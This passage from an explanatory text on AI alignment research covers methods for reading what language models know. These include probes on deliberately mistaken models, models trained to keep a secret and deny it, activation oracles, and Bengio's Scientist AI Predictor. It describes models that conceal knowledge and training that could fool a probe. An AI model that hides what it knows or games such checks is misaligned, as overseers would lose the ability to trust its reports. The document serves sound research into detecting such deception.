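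Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the probe outputs from all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the pattern on a new question departed from the usual one. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. The detector did worse on most of the datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it responded at least partly to how the model produced its answer and not only to the name Bob.

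### Models trained to keep a secret

Bob's models gave wrong answers, but they weren't trained to hide anything. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as one to reply in Polish, but wouldn't reveal it. A third gave advice suited to a woman or a man but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender.

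A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. In some tests, it received information from the secret-keeper's activations. One technique, the logit lens, applies the network's last step to activations from a middle layer, turning them into word predictions. When the third model denied knowing the user's gender, the logit lens could show words associated with women.

This information helped the auditor, but a simpler trick usually worked better. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With tricks like this, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. Every method largely failed to reveal the secret word when the prompts asked for it directly.

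Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from activations by noting that a model can refuse a question about its secret without using it. The secret is stored in the network's weights and appears in the activations only when the model uses it. Activations were more helpful when the prompts were ordinary requests that made the model use its secret. Someone who wants to read a system's knowledge from its activations may therefore have to find a task that requires that knowledge, which is difficult if nobody knows what to look for.

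An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for reading activations on the secret word. That draft's training data contained no unrelated conversations, so the models' activations always leaned towards the secret. When the researchers added ten times as many unrelated examples, the advantage disappeared. *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a broader test by Fornasiere and colleagues, who planted unusual habits in 54 small models using seven training methods. The ease of uncovering a habit depended strongly on the method, and they concluded that models of this kind may be poor stand-ins for real ones. A real system would acquire its knowledge over long and varied training, so these tests don't show how easily researchers could read that knowledge.

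### Asking another model what the activations mean

A probe answers only the question it was fitted to. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the model it examines, with extra training. Its prompt contains placeholder words followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the activation vectors $\mathbf{v}$ to the oracle's own activations $\mathbf{h}$:

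$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\| \, \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The fraction has the direction of $\mathbf{v}$ and a length of 1, and multiplying it by $\|\mathbf{h}\|$ makes the added vector as long as the oracle's own. In about a million training examples, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, or predicted the words before or after the ones the activations came from.

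The oracles were not trained on activations from the secret-keeping models, but they outperformed earlier methods for reading activations. They scored 59 percent on the encoded instruction, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method, and 21 percent on the secret word, compared with 4 percent. On two of the three secrets, they matched or beat the best text-only methods.

These are useful gains, but with a 21 percent success rate, the oracle is still wrong about the secret word about four times out of five. It also answers when it has little evidence, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. A scoring rule could help, since the developers know the right answers to its training questions.

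The oracle also might not be reporting what the other model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer the question from that text. Suppose a model reads a report about a patient and misjudges the illness. An oracle that reconstructs the report and makes its own diagnosis might give the right answer, but we would not learn what the first model had concluded. Similarly, some of the chess explanations that o3 wrote from concept names were useful because o3 added its own knowledge.

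Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracles read more than the prompt's text, using models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The activations came from a prompt that gave only a name, so reconstructing the prompt could not reveal, for instance, the person's favourite food. The oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of such questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent before training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly. So the oracles read something beyond the text, but they miss most of what the models learned. The open models themselves answered more than 80 percent correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

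### The truth, or what a person would say?

A probe that gives the correct answer every time in tests may still be detecting something other than the model's own view. People supply the probe's labels, and on questions they can label correctly, "this is true" and "an informed person would say this is true" fit the labels equally well. A capable language model probably represents both, since it has to predict what people write. If the probe detects the second, it will fail on the questions where the system knows better than people do.

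The Alice and Bob experiments don't rule this out. They separate the truth from what the model says, but not from what an informed person would say, because that person would answer all the questions correctly. The same applies to the secrets, which the researchers know because they chose them.

Avoiding human labels doesn't remove the problem. One method that does without them looks for a direction in the activations where the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as consistent beliefs require. But a person's opinions can also have this property, even when they are wrong. The method was also fragile in tests by Mallen and colleagues. In one model, it recovered 67 percent of the gap between Bob's answers and the correct ones when all the questions had the same wording, but none of it when the wording varied. Ending each varied question with the same sentence raised the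 figure to 52 percent.

Chess would allow a better test. Researchers could take a language model that has learned to play at a superhuman level and fit a probe to positions where grandmasters and engines agree about who is winning. They could then apply the probe to positions where the two disagree and further play proves the engines right. If the probe matched the engines rather than the grandmasters, it would have found more than what people say, which would be good evidence that probes can find knowledge that people lack, at least about who wins.

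Reading activations has an advantage over rewarding behaviour, because Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only training that depends solely on what a system does. They suggest using the system's internal workings for feedback as future work. But if developers rewarded a system for satisfying a probe, training could change the activations without changing what the system reports. Searching for sequences that AlphaFold scores highly carries a similar risk, because the search can exploit errors in the score.

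### A system that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what is true without pursuing goals in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal to develop it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with today's assistants, which learn to please their users and therefore to choose answers for their effects. A November 2026 article from Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, describes the system as still being built.

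*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. The central component, the Predictor, receives a question $y$ and context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a fixed prior and updating on all the data.

The data must be prepared so that the Predictor doesn't learn to repeat superstitions as GPT-3 did. Where a text says that broken mirrors bring bad luck, a program would record that a certain author said so on a certain date, which is true even if the superstition is false. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would enter the data as facts. The statement "broken mirrors bring bad luck" becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from the records.

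Hearing a claim is evidence for it only to the extent that people are more likely to make the claim when it is true. Suppose the Predictor initially gives a claim a probability of 50 percent. If people would repeat the claim 90 percent of the time whether or not it was true, hearing it from them leaves the probability at 50 percent. If a laboratory would report it 80 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, the laboratory's report multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to 89 percent.

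The Predictor can also use intermediate statements from a second component, the Explainer. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will need repairs this year, and the Explainer proposes the statement that its steel is corroded. If the Predictor gives corrosion a probability of 0.6, and repairs a probability of 0.9 with corrosion and 0.2 without it, the answer is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

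The stated reason is part of the calculation, so changing the probability of corrosion would change the answer. This is better than an explanation that a model adds after making a forecast. The explanation may still be incomplete, because the network could have produced the figures of 0.9 and 0.2 for reasons that don't appear in it.

Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its own answers. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail frightens its customers into withdrawing their money. A system trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn that confident predictions of failure come true. The Predictor would instead train on a fixed set of data, and the results of its forecasts could enter only the data for a later training run. Forecasting projects that train on outcomes can ignore this restriction as long as nobody acts on their models' answers.

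### Does the design secure honest answers?

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with about the same training error, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such Predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The authors argue that both quantities are small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, or very large errors, and training doesn't reward the harm.

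The argument depends on both factors being small in a real system. It also concerns harm, not honesty in general. One false answer about whether the diamond is in the vault would take no coordination, so the argument gives no reason to expect such an answer to be rare.

Bengio and colleagues also define honesty differently. They call the Predictor honest if it approximates the ideal posterior and isn't influenced by the effects of its answers, whereas Friedl and colleagues compare an answer with what the system itself finds most probable. A network could contain a better estimate than the one it outputs, and training would detect this only if the better estimate also improved its predictions of the data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve the problem of latent knowledge, because some of what a network represents may never take the form of a sentence.

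Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) Removing the motive to deceive doesn't determine what "true" means in the Predictor. Most of its data would be records of what people said. The variable "X is true" is supposed to explain these records, but "informed people believe X" might explain them just as well, or better where people are wrong. A Predictor that had learned the second meaning would be an evaluation simulator, even without a goal of pleasing anyone.

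Bengio and colleagues reply that facts explain the data more simply than informed opinion does. If a disease spreads through water, that fact explains what doctors write, where people fall ill and what laboratories find in wells, whereas a variable for informed opinion explains only what doctors write. If training favors simpler explanations, it doesn't treat the two Predictors equally, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. The argument is plausible where a fact has many observable effects, but weaker where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. Bengio and colleagues themselves treat the preference for facts as an assumption that needs testing.

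The program that rewrites the data has a specification but no finished method. Once a working version exists, developers could test the Predictor by withholding the measurements that settle some question, while keeping people's mistaken claims about it and enough indirect evidence to reveal the mistake. The Predictor's answer would show whether it had learned to estimate the fact or people's opinion.
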